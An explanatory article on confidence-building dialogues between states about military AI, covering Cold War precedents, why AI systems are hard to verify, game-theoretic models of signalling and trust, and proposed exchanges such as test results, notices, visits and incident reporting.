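# Confidence-building dialogues among states on the military use of AI

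## What confidence-building measures are and why military AI is a hard case

Confidence-building dialogues on military AI are the talks, joint statements and regular meetings through which governments try to lower the risk of misreading one another's military use of AI. They are not treaties and do not limit any weapons. Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, whether for logistics, intelligence, recommending targets or steering weapons that guide themselves. The methods come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements for nuclear crises and for warships that sailed too close to each other.

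A wargame published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, illustrates this kind of misreading. It was set in a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and Japan had all fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side could not see the point of the move. The blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, perhaps thinking the risk was low because nobody would die. Japan and the United States judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

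Neither side had predicted these events. A wargame's outcome depends on who plays it, so this one is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but it revealed two problems. One side could not interpret an order that came from a machine, and the other probably misjudged how its opponents would react to losing machines. RAND also concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation, and that machines will likely be worse than people at understanding the signals states use to back down.

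### Definition and types

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step that states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other, such as sharing information or giving notice of an exercise. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the standard UN wording, "planned procedures to prevent hostilities". The UN adds the aims of averting escalation, reducing military tension and building mutual trust. Puscas sorts the measures into three types.

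| Type | What states do | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell others about policies, activities or coming events; admit visitors | Notice of planned spacecraft launches |
| Cooperation | Name contact points, consult, train one another | A global directory of contacts for cyber incidents |
| Constraint | Hold back from certain activities | A cap on the number of exercises with more than 40,000 troops in three years |

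Constraint is the kind of CBM closest to arms control, and states have agreed to it less often in large multilateral forums than in bilateral or regional ones. A cap on exercises limits what an army does with its tanks but lets it keep them. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes arms control as agreement to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons. A state that gives up a weapon needs verification because it is in danger if its rival cheats. CBMs can work without proof, though some provide for inspections, because a state that announces an exercise loses little if the other side keeps quiet.

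The distinction matters in current diplomacy. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, assesses both as CBMs because neither would restrain AI development in either country or shift the balance between them, and neither comes with enforcement or verification. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wrote that such talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue on reducing risk as an arms control negotiation.

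A CBM is also a political promise rather than a binding legal rule. Breaking one can still have consequences, and Puscas notes that governments have reacted sternly when others abruptly dropped long-standing voluntary practices. In an earlier framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) accepts that CBMs cannot replace treaties and that their voluntary character has weakened implementation, but adds that it has at times encouraged states to take part. Governments disagree about whether CBMs or binding rules should come first. In the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that CBMs complement binding rules and make sense only in the context of such rules. Türkiye wanted CBMs first, as part of a step-by-step approach. The United Kingdom said in 2023 that a treaty could not adequately meet the need for risk mitigation and confidence-building.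 These positions match what each state already thought about a treaty, so support for CBMs is weak evidence that a state will be willing to accept limits later.

Ordinary defence cooperation also differs in purpose from confidence-building measures (CBMs). Allies exchange data and train together to fight better side by side, and do not need to persuade each other that no attack is coming. Participants in a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024 recalled that states had historically agreed CBMs with their adversaries.

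### Two cases that test the definition

The United States and China have military communication links on paper, but CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) found that the two countries had not been using them as Washington and Moscow once did, even as close encounters between their forces increased. Beijing had frequently rebuffed American efforts to restore the links, though there were some signs of progress by early 2024. In CNAS's view, China treats contact as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, while the United States considers it most useful when relations are at their worst.

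A hotline that goes unanswered is still a confidence-building measure in purpose, but in practice it is only equipment, because the measure depends on both sides habitually answering. Puscas holds that states must jointly develop and apply the procedures behind such a measure for it to work. An unanswered hotline may even do harm, because a government that calls in a crisis and gets no reply has to interpret the silence. CNAS warns that one side may treat the violation of an agreement in a crisis as grounds for escalating in return.

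It is harder to say whether a declaration signed only by friendly states is a CBM. The signatories had little to fear from each other beforehand, so among themselves the text is ordinary coordination. If it is a CBM at all, it is one towards the states that did not sign, and only to the extent that they learn from it how the signatories will behave. CNAS sees value in such declarations because like-minded states can form "islands" of agreed norms that influence states outside the group. In a wargame that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, the expert players similarly judged that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused them, or accepted and then flouted them (Breaking Defense, 2024). That benefit, however, comes from safer American and allied drones and does not depend on what China believes. Puscas is more cautious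 about what documents alone can achieve. National AI defence strategies can signal an intention to act responsibly, but they do not in themselves build trust among adversaries, open a communication channel or settle how to handle an incident.

### Where the idea came from

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 persuaded the American and Soviet governments that they needed a faster way to reach each other. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, at first a telegraph circuit and a radiotelegraph circuit, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated dangerous manoeuvres and the harassment of ships, gave the two navies ways to communicate the presence of submarines and the movements of surface vessels, and committed them to consult regularly.

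The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and invite observers, all voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification provisions, and the Vienna Document of 1990 brought on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. These measures have a mixed record, but later proposals for AI follow their pattern.

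### Who talks, and in what form

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. In official dialogue (track 1), governments talk to governments. In semi-official dialogue (track 1.5), officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Unofficial dialogue (track 2) is between people who hold no government post, such as academics and retired officers. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson with replies from American and Chinese participants, is one of its products.

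Track 2 talks don't commit governments to anything, which makes them safe to hold but, as CNAS observes, also limits what they can achieve. Participants can raise ideas that an official could not, and some participants later enter government. Private talks between militaries carry more weight. An officer can ask what an autonomous vessel will do when another ship approaches, and get an answer without a domestic audience listening. But the less states trust each other, the more they need these talks and the harder the talks are to arrange.

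States have relied on three forms of confidence-building for military AI. Rivals hold confidential talks, and the public learns only what each government includes in its readout, its own summary of the meeting. Like-minded states jointly publish their position on military AI. Friendly states hold regular partner meetings to compare policy and practice. Only the confidential talks resemble the Cold War model of two adversaries facing each other. The other two forms reach rivals indirectly, if at all.

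### Why AI is harder than tanks or missiles

The European measures of the Cold War dealt largely with things an observer could see, such as troop movements, tanks in a training area, or a warship on a collision course. Much of what matters about military AI is invisible from outside. In a reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". First, AI software with military uses, such as offensive cyber tools, is likely to be present in both civilian and military networks. Second, within the armed forces, an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs AI from one that does not.

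In CNAS's analysis of uncrewed ships and aircraft, an outsider can often check where a vessel is, how it moves, what markings and lights it carries, what it broadcasts and sometimes whether it is armed. They cannot readily check whether a person is steering it remotely, what it is programmed to do if another ship comes close, or whether a navy or a contractor operates it. However, CNAS acknowledged in 2021 that AI might make military power easier to judge, because states will also use it to collect and analyse intelligence. That would help them find and count platforms, but it would do less to reveal the code on board.

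A software update can also change how a system behaves. A navy could make a remotely piloted boat autonomous overnight without altering the hull, whereas a count of missiles stays roughly right until a factory delivers more. Any description a state gives its rival, and any inspection it permits, therefore holds for only one version of the system. Players in the RAND wargame switched their systems between autonomy settings to signal resolve, but at sea an opponent might well not notice the change.

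Another difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. In December 2016, a Chinese naval ship seized a US Navy underwater glider in the South China Sea. White and Roskar, in *So China Grabbed Our Ocean Drone*, described such gliders as purely scientific instruments that are sold commercially, but to the Chinese crew, this one was an American naval device in contested waters. Huang reported at the time that the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries had adopted two years earlier, did not cover underwater drones.

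In June 2026, a Lightfish, a 12-foot uncrewed boat owned by the private Californian company Seasats, came within several hundred metres of a Chinese guided-missile destroyer off the Philippine island of Luzon, and the destroyer changed course. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, stress that neither a flag, nor a name on the hull, nor an identification signal would have proved who owned the boat. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) adds that boats of this model have carried electronic warfare equipment as well as ordinary cameras, and that Seasats has won more than $100 million in US government contracts. A Chinese captain could reasonably have taken the boat for an American military one. Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war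 privatised* describes a possible escalation in which the destroyer's crew assumes that the boat carries explosives and blames Manila or Washington. An agreement between governments would have covered the encounter only if it included private operators.

Showing the other side how a system works is the obvious remedy for these problems, but it can expose the system's weaknesses. Puscas notes that attacking a machine-learning system is generally easier, and takes less expertise, than designing one, so details of the model or its training data are useful to an enemy. CNAS mentions that a rival may also deliberately provoke an uncrewed vessel to see how its programming reacts. Physical access reveals more than observation does. In September 2026 Iran said it had captured an American autonomous submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, while the Pentagon said the vessel had malfunctioned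 (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). Analysts told Stone and Jeans (2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*) that Iran would almost certainly try to open up the hardware, though the software had built-in defences. A government that worries about what an enemy could learn from a captured drone will not readily give inspectors the same access. According to CNAS, China also tends to believe that verification favours the stronger party, which gives it another reason for reluctance.

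A state may be candid and still not know what its system will do. CNAS points out that even rule-based autonomous systems can be too complex for their operators to foresee every action. If such a system fires on a foreign ship, the other government has to guess whether the shot was ordered or accidental, and the owner may need time to find out. Navies can reduce this problem for vessels by agreeing how the vessels should behave in public view, but other states can't observe a decision-support system in the same way. Its recommendations appear on a commander's screen, and a foreign government sees only the order that follows, so that government depends almost wholly on what the other side chooses to tell it about this kind of AI.

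## How talk is supposed to produce trust

The case for dialogue depends on four claims all being true: some conflicts start because states misperceive each other, talking gives a rival information it lacks, the rival believes that information, and it then acts with more restraint. A rival that disbelieves the truth, or believes it and sees an opportunity, is as dangerous as before. Scholars developed most of the arguments for and against these claims when thinking about navies and missiles, long before governments began to discuss military AI.

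### Whether conflicts start from misperception

The classic account is by Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A navy that can protect its own country's trade can also cut off another country's. Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when leaders do not understand it. They know they armed for defence, assume that everyone else knows it too, and so take a neighbour's alarm as a sign of bad intentions. When US senators examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet government was simply afraid. He told them that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

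In Jervis's analysis, the security dilemma almost disappears when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other by what they buy. Military AI provides little evidence of this kind, since the same targeting software can serve a coastal battery or an invasion fleet. A government that can't infer intentions from equipment has to ask about them, which is the basic reason for a dialogue.

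Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that misperception explains much by itself. War brings losses to both sides, so both would normally be better off with some settlement than with fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in fighting it. Each can then expect 40 from war, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better. If one side has merely misjudged the other's strength, talking ought to correct the mistake, so a proper explanation of war has to show why talking fails.

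Fearon gives two main reasons. One is that leaders have private information about their strength and their will to fight, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting it. Say one of the two states has a secret AI system that raises its chance of winning to 75%. It will accept no less than 65, while its rival, which still thinks the odds are even, will concede no more than 60. The stronger state could close the gap by proving it has the system, but a claim alone wouldn't prove it, because a weak state would claim the same, and a demonstration might teach the rival how to defeat the system.

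The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good settlement but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack early even if the two understand each other perfectly. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI, and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Talk can do little in that case, because a promise of restraint would not bind the state that developed it first.

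The reply is that confidence-building measures mostly address a different kind of event from the wars Fearon set out to explain, which rational leaders choose. If an autonomous boat rams a foreign warship without orders, both governments have an interest in establishing that nobody ordered it. But a government that had ordered the ramming would also call it an accident, so an explanation after the event is weak evidence. Information that a state gives beforehand about how its systems behave and fail is harder to tailor to the incident. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues for talks partly on the ground that exchanging views helps each side distinguish accidents from intended uses.

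Governments can also mistake a hostile state for a benign one. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, believed that Hitler only wanted to settle limited and legitimate grievances. They were alert to the security dilemma and wrongly thought Germany was in one. Dialogue with a government that does intend to attack can produce the same false comfort. So the first claim is true of some pairs of states, and a government has to decide whether it belongs to such a pair without knowing the other side's intentions.

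### Whether talks carry new information

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a formal model of crisis bargaining to show that a state that is ready to fight may hide its resolve, even when revealing it would have made the rival give way and prevented a war. The rival would probably use the warning to prepare, so the state acts as if it were unresolved, hoping to catch the rival off guard. States have the same incentive to hide any new AI capability that depends on surprise, so a delegation is unlikely to volunteer how well its drone swarm performs.

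Other information keeps its value when a state shares it. A navy gains if foreign captains know that its uncrewed boats hold their course when a ship approaches, since it would lose a boat in a collision, which might also start a crisis. Private military talks suit such exchanges, and CNAS says they allow more detailed discussion than public statements do. Warnings also keep their value when shared. CNAS argues that the United States can use diplomacy to strengthen deterrence by telling a rival how it would respond to specific behaviour, in reply to critics of talks with Beijing who say that diplomacy encourages accommodation.

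The useful agenda for these dialogues is narrower than "military AI". It covers how systems behave when they meet foreign forces, which acts a state would treat as an attack, and how its officers would handle a malfunction. Rivals worry most about how good each other's systems are, but both sides have reason to withhold that information or mislead.

### Whether the rival believes what it hears

A statement is cheap talk if making it does not in itself disadvantage the speaker, so an insincere state could make it as easily as a sincere one. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Trager quotes, wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary". Cheap talk can still convey information, however. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender reports. In this model,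 the sender can credibly report only a range within which the truth lies, and talk is more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how closely people supervise a navy's uncrewed boats, and a rival initially considers every value equally likely. The navy wants the rival's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. It wants to seem somewhat more cautious than it is, but not too much, because a rival that believes an officer directs every manoeuvre will treat every accident as deliberate. If the navy gave exact figures, it would inflate them, the rival would discount them, and soon the rival would learn nothing from them.

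The navy can credibly convey at most whether the value is above or below 0.3. On hearing "low" the rival guesses 0.15, and on hearing "high" it guesses 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A navy whose true value is exactly 0.3 would like the rival to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. Navies below 0.3 therefore prefer to say "low", and those above it prefer to say "high". If the navy wanted to inflate the estimate by only 0.02, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted to inflate the estimate by 0.25 or more, its statements would carry no information.

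*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains that talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but nothing useful when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Military rivals fall between these extremes because they compete for advantage but both want to avoid an accidental war. This suggests that they can believe each other more readily about collisions at sea than about the state of their arsenals.

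Trager's example of informative cheap talk is a job applicant. An employer hiring a pilot can learn something by asking about flying experience, because an applicant who lies may end up having to fly a plane without it. The historical case is from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It moved no troops and staked no reputation before its public, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. The unwelcome message was believable because Germany risked its relations with Russia by sending it, and would have had no reason to take that risk if it did not care what happened to Austria.

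Trager's argument supports private warnings better than reassurances, because an insincere government risks nothing by telling a rival what it wants to hear. Most statements about military AI are reassurances, such as a promise that a human will approve every strike.

### Costly signals and a worked example

Reassurance usually needs a costly signal, an act that an insincere state would be less willing to perform. (Trager notes that game theorists use the term more narrowly, for acts with a direct cost to the sender.) Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that the domestic public will punish them for breaking. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure,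 where a sender can stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. A published pledge is near the cheap-talk end, and letting foreign observers watch a weapon system being tested is some way towards verifiable disclosure.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a rival thinks it 50% likely that a state requires human approval for strikes, and call such a state restrained. Suppose also that 95% of restrained states would publish a pledge to require human approval, and that 80% of unrestrained ones would publish it too. After the state publishes the pledge, the probability that it is restrained is

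(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.54.

If 70% of restrained states but only 10% of unrestrained ones would admit observers to their system tests, the same calculation gives 0.88.

| Act | Restrained states that would do it | Unrestrained states that would do it | Belief if the state does it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a pledge | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Admit observers to tests | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

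The result depends on how much more likely restrained states are than unrestrained ones to take each step. A restrained state is only about 1.2 times as likely to publish the pledge, but seven times as likely to admit observers. When nearly every state pledges, a refusal is informative, and it lowers the belief that a state is restrained from 50% to 20% (last column). A weak pledge may therefore reveal more about the states that stay out than about those that join, provided they do not stay out for an unrelated reason, such as preferring a binding treaty.

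The example is simplified, and its figures are invented. A real government does not know what share of unrestrained states would admit observers, and a suspicious one will suspect a staged test. If it believes that half of unrestrained states would stage one, the visit raises its confidence only to 58%. The example also assumes that a state is either restrained or not, and that this never changes. In practice, "human approval" could mean an officer studying each target for an hour or clicking through a list, and a software update could change the system after the observers leave. The calculation also omits the possibility that making a pledge changes the state that makes it.

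### Whether belief leads to restraint

A government has reasons to stay armed even if it believes its rival today. Jervis writes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even a perfect inspection system could not rule out the other side turning aggressive later. Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, conclude that states must always assume the worst. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe this school's main objection to reassurance as a "Goldilocks problem". A cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for a peaceful state to make when states feel insecure, but when they feel secure it is so safe that a hostile state will make it too, in order to deceive.

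The leading reply is a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which Yoder and Haynes set out and tested. Kydd defines trust as how likely a state thinks it is that the other side is benign, meaning that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a benign player gets 2 points if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. If benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not, a benign player does better by cooperating once only when its trust is above 50%.

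Suppose, using the figures from the Bayes example, that a rival starts with 40% trust and treats "restrained" as a stand-in for "benign". A pledge raises its trust to 44%, which is too low for it to cooperate, but admitting observers raises it to 82%, which is enough. A signal can therefore be real evidence and still not change what the rival does, because it leaves trust below the level at which the rival would act differently.

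Kydd's solution is to let states play twice, first for smaller stakes and then for larger ones. A hostile player values the chance to exploit others, so by cooperating in the first round it gives up something that a benign player does not. If the first stakes are tiny, the hostile player will give up that gain to cheat later. If they are large, a benign player will not risk cooperating. At some stakes in between, only benign players cooperate. With the payoffs above and 20% trust, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. With 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Kydd is right that the range never disappears, but distrustful governments would have to choose stakes within a narrow range without knowing each other's payoffs.

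Yoder and Haynes tested the mechanism in the laboratory and found an effect in the predicted direction, with players identifying benign partners best when the first stakes were moderate. But the effect was much smaller than the model predicts, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, whereas Kydd's model predicts that it should only require a smaller first step. Unlike governments, the players had no intelligence services or generals to advise them. Still, the experiment is discouraging for military AI, where the states with most to gain from reassurance start from low trust.

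Another worry is that restraint will be one-sided. Sceptics in Washington expect any agreement to constrain the United States more than China, and CNAS, which favours talks, concedes that Beijing has a poor record of complying with earlier commitments, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Jervis's analysis suggests an answer to this worry. The harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, so a state that could withstand being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. Jervis also recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at each step.

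### Other routes from talk to restraint

So far, this section has described how talk is supposed to produce trust by correcting a rival's beliefs. Supporters of dialogue also expect it to settle what words mean, bind states to their promises, spread norms and build habits of contact. These effects depend on different conditions, and a dialogue can achieve one without another.

States must agree on what their terms mean before they can signal to each other. Trager assumes that the two sides already share a language, which is reasonable for a threat of war but much less so for "human control". One government may mean that a person approves each target, and another that a person approved the mission and can call it off. A rival can therefore believe a government's claim of human control and still be wrong about what the machine will do.

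Talks can expose such differences without either side having to trust the other, because neither reveals a capability by explaining what it means by a word. But states may prefer to keep a term vague so that they can all sign the same text, and a glossary won't resolve deliberate vagueness. CNAS attributes the slow development of norms for cyberspace partly to the lack of agreed basic definitions and partly to some countries' interest in avoiding limits on their behaviour.

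A public promise works differently, by changing the incentives of the state that makes it. Fearon calls this tying hands. If voters, legislators or allies would punish a government for breaking its word, the government has more reason to keep it, which makes the promise more believable. CNAS notes that officials who want stricter safeguards can also point to a published commitment when they argue with colleagues inside a ministry.

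Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, challenges the idea that states bind themselves at all. Drawing largely on Cold War crises and conflicts, Reiter argues that leaders fear being drawn into the wrong war, and so make commitments that leave them a way out. Reiter studies promises to fight, whereas the danger of a promise of restraint is that keeping it could lose a war. The incentive to leave a way out seems just as strong, however, and would show up in phrases such as "appropriate" levels of human judgement. Military AI adds another difficulty, since the public cannot punish a breach it never sees. People would notice if a government failed to defend an ally, but probably not if an officer stopped reading an AI system's recommendations before approving them. CNAS also warns that a statement plainly at odds with a state's conduct is unconvincing and can damage both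 the state's credibility and the norm.

Norms can spread by imitation, whatever a rival believes about the states that start the process. In the standard theory of norm diffusion, this happens in three stages. First, campaigners and a few leading governments persuade others to adopt a new standard. Once enough states have adopted it, the rest follow quickly (a "cascade") because they want to appear legitimate, to belong or to be well thought of. Finally, people take the standard for granted and stop debating it.

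Women's suffrage is the model case of a norm that spread quickly once enough states had adopted it. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 states to give women the vote, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and a treaty followed that December. In both cases, the rapid spread began when roughly a third of the world's states supported the norm. A third of today's UN members would be about 65 states. By CNAS's count in May 2026, 55 states, including the United States, supported the Political Declaration, the US-led pledge on military AI from 2023.

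That comparison makes the pledge look stronger than it is. The theory counts states that have adopted a norm, and signing a general text is a weaker act than giving women the vote. The theory also gives special weight to "critical" states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France mattered to the landmine ban because they produced mines, and for military AI the critical states are the ones building the most capable systems. The ban did spread without the United States, so one state's absence need not stop a norm from spreading. But the theory doesn't explain why the tipping point comes when it does, and clear, specific norms are said to spread more easily than vague ones. "No landmines" is clearer than "appropriate human control" and easier for outsiders to check.

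Regular contact requires the least of the participants. According to an older theory of European integration, people who often work together on technical tasks come to find each other predictable, and trust grows out of the routine. Regular meetings between officers may have a similar effect. Even without trust, each side learns whom to call, how that person usually talks and how long an answer normally takes, so it can recognize an odd reply or an unusually long silence. But cause and effect may run the other way, with states meeting regularly because they already get on. Since distrust makes talks harder to arrange, governments would have to establish regular meetings while relations are calm and keep holding them when relations worsen. If either side cancels whenever it is angry, the other mainly learns that it can't count on the meetings.

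### What openness costs

The acts that most reassure a rival are often those that would most help it in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but that information may also make the state easier to attack. Two states that would both prefer a limit will go without one if no arrangement can show compliance without creating this vulnerability.

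The software and logs that would prove that a military AI targeting system waits for human approval could also help an enemy defeat it. States can offer less revealing evidence, for instance by demonstrating the approval procedure but withholding the model. A rival then has to trust that the other side's forces use the procedure it was shown.

The Bayes example can include the fear of exposure. Suppose this fear cuts the share of restrained states willing to admit observers from 70% to 20%, and the share of unrestrained ones from 10% to 3%. A visit would still be strong evidence, raising belief that a state is restrained from 50% to 87%, but visits would be rare because even among restrained states, four out of five would now refuse. Refusal would lower belief only to 45%, because it had become normal.

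Confidential talks encourage candour because, as CNAS notes, officials feel less pressure to save face or look strong. They can admit that a system misbehaved or ask a question that would look weak if a newspaper reported it. Trager cites earlier work that found, by similar logic, that a private threat is sometimes better than a public one because the other side can back down without humiliation. But a secret promise does not bind the government that makes it, because the public cannot punish the government for breaking it. Other states also cannot imitate a promise they have not heard.

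A government still has a reason to keep its word in private, because it wants to be believed next time. Trager reports research by Anne Sartori showing that the fear of being caught in a bluff can be enough to make private diplomacy credible. This depends on bluffs being discovered. A navy that lies about how its patrol boats respond to an approaching ship will probably be found out within months, since foreign crews meet the boats at sea. But a government that lies about how carefully its officers check an AI system's list of targets may never be found out. Governments can try to combine private and public dialogue by publishing part of what they agree in private, but officials who expect publication will be more guarded in the talks.

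## What states could exchange, and what they say they would accept

Researchers and diplomats have proposed about a dozen things that governments could tell or show each other about military AI. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) divides confidence-building measures into those based on capability, such as data exchanges and verification agreements, and those based on behaviour, such as hotlines and structured talks. The paper mainly favours behaviour-based measures because software is hard to judge from outside, and it argues that exchanging information can work without verification. That is more plausible for conduct at sea, which a rival will later see, than for what officers do in a command post.

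### Policies, tests and definitions

The least demanding proposal is for states to describe their policies to one another. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) builds on the current version of the Vienna Document, which commits members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to exchange their plans for the size, training, equipment and budgets of their forces. Any member can ask another for clarification. Miotto proposes that members voluntarily add their spending on military AI, the weapons that contain it and their doctrines for using it. This should stop neighbours from mistaking a new purchase for a change of intentions. If a state sends a self-navigating surveillance drone to its border, the neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works. Miotto does not expect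 members to amend the document soon, because Russia's war against Ukraine has eroded trust among them.

States could also tell other governments, or the public, how they check whether a new weapon is lawful, including which steps the review involves and which departments take part. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry out such reviews. The aim of describing them is to correct the belief that a rival fields AI weapons without any legal check. The United States already promotes strict reviews but does not share its reviews of specific weapons. However, a description of the procedure is little evidence that a state follows it, because a careless state could copy one from a careful state.

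States could publish their procedures for testing military AI or agree on common standards. In a 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worry about a "race to the bottom" in which each military shortens its tests because it thinks its rivals are doing so. Exchanges about testing could correct that belief, but they may also help an adversary build more reliable weapons. A government therefore has to decide whether it fears an enemy's AI more if it works or if it causes accidents. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only how the testing bureaucracy works, which reveals less but also gives a suspicious rival less evidence that tests aren't being shortened.

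Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, want signatories of the Political Declaration to exchange test results as well, including those of red teams, who try to make a model misbehave. If a state discloses a fault that later causes an incident, other governments have more reason to believe the incident was a malfunction. This partly answers the objection that any government would call a hostile act an accident, but a state could also disclose a fault to have an excuse ready. Shoker and colleagues concede that tests give only a partial view of a large model, so some faults will surprise the owner too.

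States could exchange lists defining the terms their own forces use. The lists would be meant to prevent misreadings of words such as "autonomous", which one military may apply to a boat that another would call remotely piloted. OSCE members agreed in 2013 to exchange such lists for cybersecurity, with a common glossary as the longer-term goal. At UNIDIR's workshop in May 2024, some delegates feared that the lack of an agreed definition of AI would hold up further measures. According to Puscas, the reply was that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon.

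Romansky also thinks that arguments over definitions have slowed the diplomacy, and would start by sorting military uses of AI by risk. This approach is modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which has four tiers from minimal to unacceptable risk but does not cover purely military systems. States that have not yet agreed on what AI is might still agree that its use in the command of nuclear weapons needs strict rules. They would find it harder to rank targeting software, because militaries often place the most value on the uses that most worry outsiders.

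### Notices, exercises, visits and incident reports

Other proposals concern particular events. A navy could notify a rival before it sends autonomous boats into disputed waters or holds an exercise with them, so that the rival does not mistake their arrival for the start of an attack. States may resist giving notice because it reveals where the boats will be and, in disputed waters, may look like asking permission. Horowitz and Scharre raise a similar objection to another of their ideas, zones that are off limits to autonomous systems. Such zones would help most where states dispute who owns the territory.

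Site visits and demonstrations let foreign officers see a system for themselves. The Vienna Document requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the other members, and Miotto would apply this rule to weapons with AI. An army could show how an armoured vehicle plans its own route without revealing the software or the training data. The visitors would better understand what the vehicle is for and would be less likely to imagine capabilities it lacks. But the host could rig the demonstration to mislead them. Miotto leaves out the Vienna Document's provisions for observing military activities, which governments would find too intrusive.

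In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis and reveal how their side would respond, whom they would call and what they would treat as an attack. In the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) suggest adding large AI models to existing exercises. One candidate is Locked Shields, a cyber exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. But NATO's cyber defence centre hosts it, so it mainly brings together friendly states. The workshop's participants recognised that even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low.

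States could report an incident immediately to the affected government, which should keep it from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. They could also keep a shared record of past incidents, from which every contributor would learn what failures look like. Miotto proposes that states record the place, the type of system and the nature of the failure, and that OSCE members use their existing communications network for this. The 2023 workshop left basic questions open, including what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one and how others could tell whether the report was accurate. The United States and China will also have to answer these questions for the incident channel that Washington has announced.

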